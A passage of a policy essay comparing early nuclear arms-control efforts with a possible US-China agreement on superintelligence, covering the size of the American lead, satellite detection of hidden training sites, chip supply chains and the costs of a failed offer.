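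The comparison with 1949 also fails in an important way, because the hydrogen bomb was a separate project that a president could decline, while superintelligence may come from the same research that improves ordinary products. Companies could therefore get most of the way to superintelligence without any government deciding that they should.

### How far ahead the leader is

Estimates of the American lead over China in AI run from almost nothing to about nine months, largely because they measure different things. In April 2026 the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4, the most capable Chinese model it had examined. Overall, the model was about eight months behind the best American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

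In July another Chinese developer, Moonshot, released Kimi K3, which beat leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI at one kind of programming. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) treated this as the end of the gap. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British and American government institutes, found K3 "significantly below" the newest frontier models on cyber tasks.

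The British institute has also compared leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with American companies' closed models. The Indian broadcaster NDTV reports its estimate that the open models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten for most of 2025. That study covered only cyber skills (Clark 2026, *Import AI 465*). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put the difference in performance at about 3 per cent. That figure cannot be converted into months, because two models that score well on a test may still be far apart on harder work. In late November, Ahmed (2026, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*) thought that Chinese models could slip up to nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training one model on another's answers.

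The estimates of the American lead over China in AI that are given in months range from four to nine, though they cover only models that companies have made available for testing. The American atomic monopoly lasted four years. Stalin's strongest objection to a freeze was that the Americans would have the bomb and he would not. A freeze on AI now would leave both countries with powerful systems, so Beijing has less reason to object on those grounds than Moscow had.

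A narrow lead also makes cheating more dangerous. York could argue that the United States would have been safe even if it had waited three years, because it had a large stock of fission bombs and more factories. If American AI companies stopped, a Chinese developer that secretly continued might overtake them within a year. Hatz describes a model of technology races by Stafford and colleagues in which closely matched competitors are especially dangerous. An agreement would also have to bind more parties. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading American developers against dozens of strong Chinese ones.

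### Can outsiders see a training run?

Bundy's test ban relied on test explosions being impossible to hide. The nearest equivalent in AI is the training run for a very large model, which takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. Most proposed AI treaties would limit the number of calculations in a run, and would need a way to detect secret runs that exceeded the limit.

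*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a data centre must be for outsiders not to notice it, measuring size in H100s, a common Nvidia chip. Outsiders can recognise a data centre in satellite images by its cooling equipment. The table combines the paper's findings with a rough calculation of how long each site would need for a run of 10²⁵ operations, assuming that an H100 can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves 40 per cent of that in practice.

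| H100 chips | Power | What outsiders can see | Time for 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | about 130 megawatts | Very large site, difficult to conceal | 3 days |
| 10,000 | about 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or big chillers, odd for so small a building | 1 month |
| 1,000 | about 1 megawatt | Chillers like those of a hospital or supermarket | 10 months |
| 100 | about 0.1 megawatts | Fits in a 12-metre container | 8 years |

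The power figure for the largest site comes from Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*.

The four proposals that name a hard limit on training put it anywhere from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. At 10²⁷, a hidden site with 10,000 chips would need about eight years to exceed the limit, and satellites would have a good chance of finding a site that could do it faster. At 10²⁴, a site with 1,000 chips could exceed the limit in a month while looking like a supermarket. Outside detection therefore works only if the limit is loose. Koopmanschap and Barten also expect that the limit will have to fall, because better algorithms need fewer operations to reach the same ability, so the longer governments wait, the smaller the sites they would have to find.

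The evidence for the 10-megawatt line is thin. It comes from one researcher's program for recognising data centres in satellite images, which found every site above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the sites in the sample were not ones that someone was trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a state could deliberately conceal sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Investigators have traced the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, and think that about a million may remain unaccounted for after they trace the rest. Scher and Thiergart note that a state could also power a secret site with something like a ship's nuclear reactor. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, add that developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many small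 sites.

Even a perfect satellite would be less useful for verifying an AI treaty than American aircraft would have been for verifying a test ban. Debris from a hydrogen bomb is proof that somebody has exploded one, but cooling towers are proof only that somebody has a lot of chips, which may be designing medicines or training a forbidden model. To find out which, inspectors would have to go inside, or the treaty would need tamper-proof cameras and devices that monitor the chips. Lilienthal's consultants faced the same problem in 1946 with plants that could make either fuel or explosive. But outsiders can spot a large data centre before its owners have trained anything in it, whereas they can detect a bomb test only after the bomb works.

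Advanced AI chips have one clear advantage over uranium for arms control, which is that few companies can make them. Groves tried to corner the world's uranium ore and failed because ore turned out to be common. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced chips, three firms make the special memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the most advanced machines for printing them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that a treaty could track every new chip from the factory, and that nobody could currently build a secret factory for the best ones. Inspectors would then have to search for hidden stocks only once, when the treaty began. But they did not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, and negotiators in the nuclear talks of 1946 and 1955 had trouble agreeing on who could inspect whose factories.

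### Military use, secrecy and politics at home

Hiroshima made people want international control and made Stalin want a bomb. AI has had no Hiroshima, so both motives are weaker. The absence of a shared shock is one of the differences mentioned most often in the work Hatz reviews. But AI is useful to nearly everyone, which gives it an appeal the bomb lacked. Robichaud says there are few nuclear states partly because most governments found little use for the weapon. Few governments will conclude the same about AI.

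Secrecy is less of an obstacle now than it was in 1949, when the United States had no information about the Soviet hydrogen bomb programme. In 2026 an American agency could test DeepSeek's model. Each government can form a reasonable idea of where the other stands, so bad guesses like those that drove the first Soviet decrees on the hydrogen bomb should be less common. The same openness also makes some failures permanent. Inspectors could have dismantled Truman's bombs, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Klyman and Piliero add that users can cheaply remove its safety features with a little more training.

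Domestic politics looks like the closest parallel to the 1940s and 1950s. *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global rules on AI, while Xi called for the two countries to cooperate on safety and keep the technology under human control. In 1946 the United States, then ahead in nuclear weapons, proposed limits that the Soviet Union refused. Now China, which is behind in AI, is asking for cooperation, and the US position resembles that of the Eisenhower administration in 1955, which, on Evangelista's account, did not want the treaty its diplomats were discussing.

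Prominent people in technology and politics have also pressed for stricter rules. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* describes weeks of such calls before the September summit. But a president who accepted limits would have to impose them on private companies, whereas Truman could have halted bomb production by ordering government factories to stop.

The nuclear case is therefore stronger evidence about whether Washington will make a serious offer than about the other links in the chain of probabilities. It should lower the estimated chance of such an offer, because four of the five proposals in Stalin's lifetime stopped at that stage. It should do less to lower the estimated chance that Beijing would accept one, because Moscow's response depended on Stalin and on a monopoly that nobody has in AI.

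### The case for offering anyway

York thought that a large enough benefit justified a small risk even at poor odds, and the same reasoning applies to an offer on AI. At a 20 per cent chance of success, the benefit has to be more than four times the harm of failure to justify the offer, and at 11 per cent more than eight times. The difference hardly matters to someone who thinks an uncontrolled race to superintelligence could end in human extinction, so the nuclear history should not change that person's mind about trying. The difference matters more to someone who expects AI to do moderate damage and great good.

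This calculation also leaves out how a partial success can be strengthened later. When the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, it had no effective verification, and France, China and several countries with active weapons programmes stayed out. Robichaud calls the early treaty "more signal than barrier". After India's test of 1974, the main exporting countries agreed on which nuclear goods needed safeguards. After inspectors found a secret Iraqi programme in 1991, the IAEA drew up tougher rules that 140 countries have since accepted. The treaty could be strengthened because many countries had already signed it, even though a critic judging it in 1970 would have called it a failure. The Baruch Plan left nothing to strengthen, because Baruch would not accept only part of it.

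A refusal can also be useful because it reveals something about the other side. The United States gave up the chance to learn this when it withdrew its positions in 1955.

### What a failed offer can cost

Opponents of this argument reply that a failed offer can waste time, damage trust or give up an advantage, and the nuclear record contains examples of each.

The talks that began in June 1946 lasted almost three and a half years and produced no agreement. Delay might do more harm with AI. If better algorithms cut the calculations needed for a dangerous model to a tenth, the legal limit has to fall tenfold too, and inspectors have to look for sites a tenth of the size. Officials also have limited attention, so years spent on a grand treaty might distract them from the modest measures Washington and Beijing have already begun, such as the channel for reporting incidents.

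A government damages trust most when it makes an offer in public and expects a refusal. The vote that Baruch forced in December 1946 allowed each side to blame the other, and by 1949 Eliot was proposing to back the rejected plan with an ultimatum. People who want to treat China as an enemy could likewise cite a failed AI treaty as proof that it cannot be reasoned with. Stimson preferred a private approach partly to avoid this danger, and a private refusal gives each side much less evidence to use against the other.

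Offering talks reduces a country's lead only if the country slows its own work while it waits. American AI companies would lose nothing by continuing to work during the talks, but stopping for six months as a sign of good faith might use up most of a lead of four to nine months. In 1946 the United States could have made such a gesture and kept its lead, because the Soviet Union was three years from its first test, but it did not. An offer is less convincing when the side making it keeps working, as Wallace's complaint about the Bikini tests showed. Washington did something similar in November, when it tightened restrictions on selling AI chips to China just before the Shenzhen meeting. *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), from the Singapore broadcaster CNA, lists the new restrictions among the strains on the truce between the two countries.

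Some forms of cooperation give away knowledge directly. Hatz cites Ding's finding that when the United States tried to share nuclear safety technology, sharing the more complex kinds took close technical cooperation and a lot of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. Inspectors inside an AI company's data centre would pose the same problem.

These drawbacks depend mostly on the kind of offer. A public treaty with a halt in advance could do serious damage if it failed. Asking Xi privately what he meant in Shenzhen, and which inspections he would allow in Chinese data centres, would take a few meetings. Soviet leaders sometimes proposed limits mainly to embarrass Washington, and Xi may be doing the same, but American officials cannot find out without asking him.
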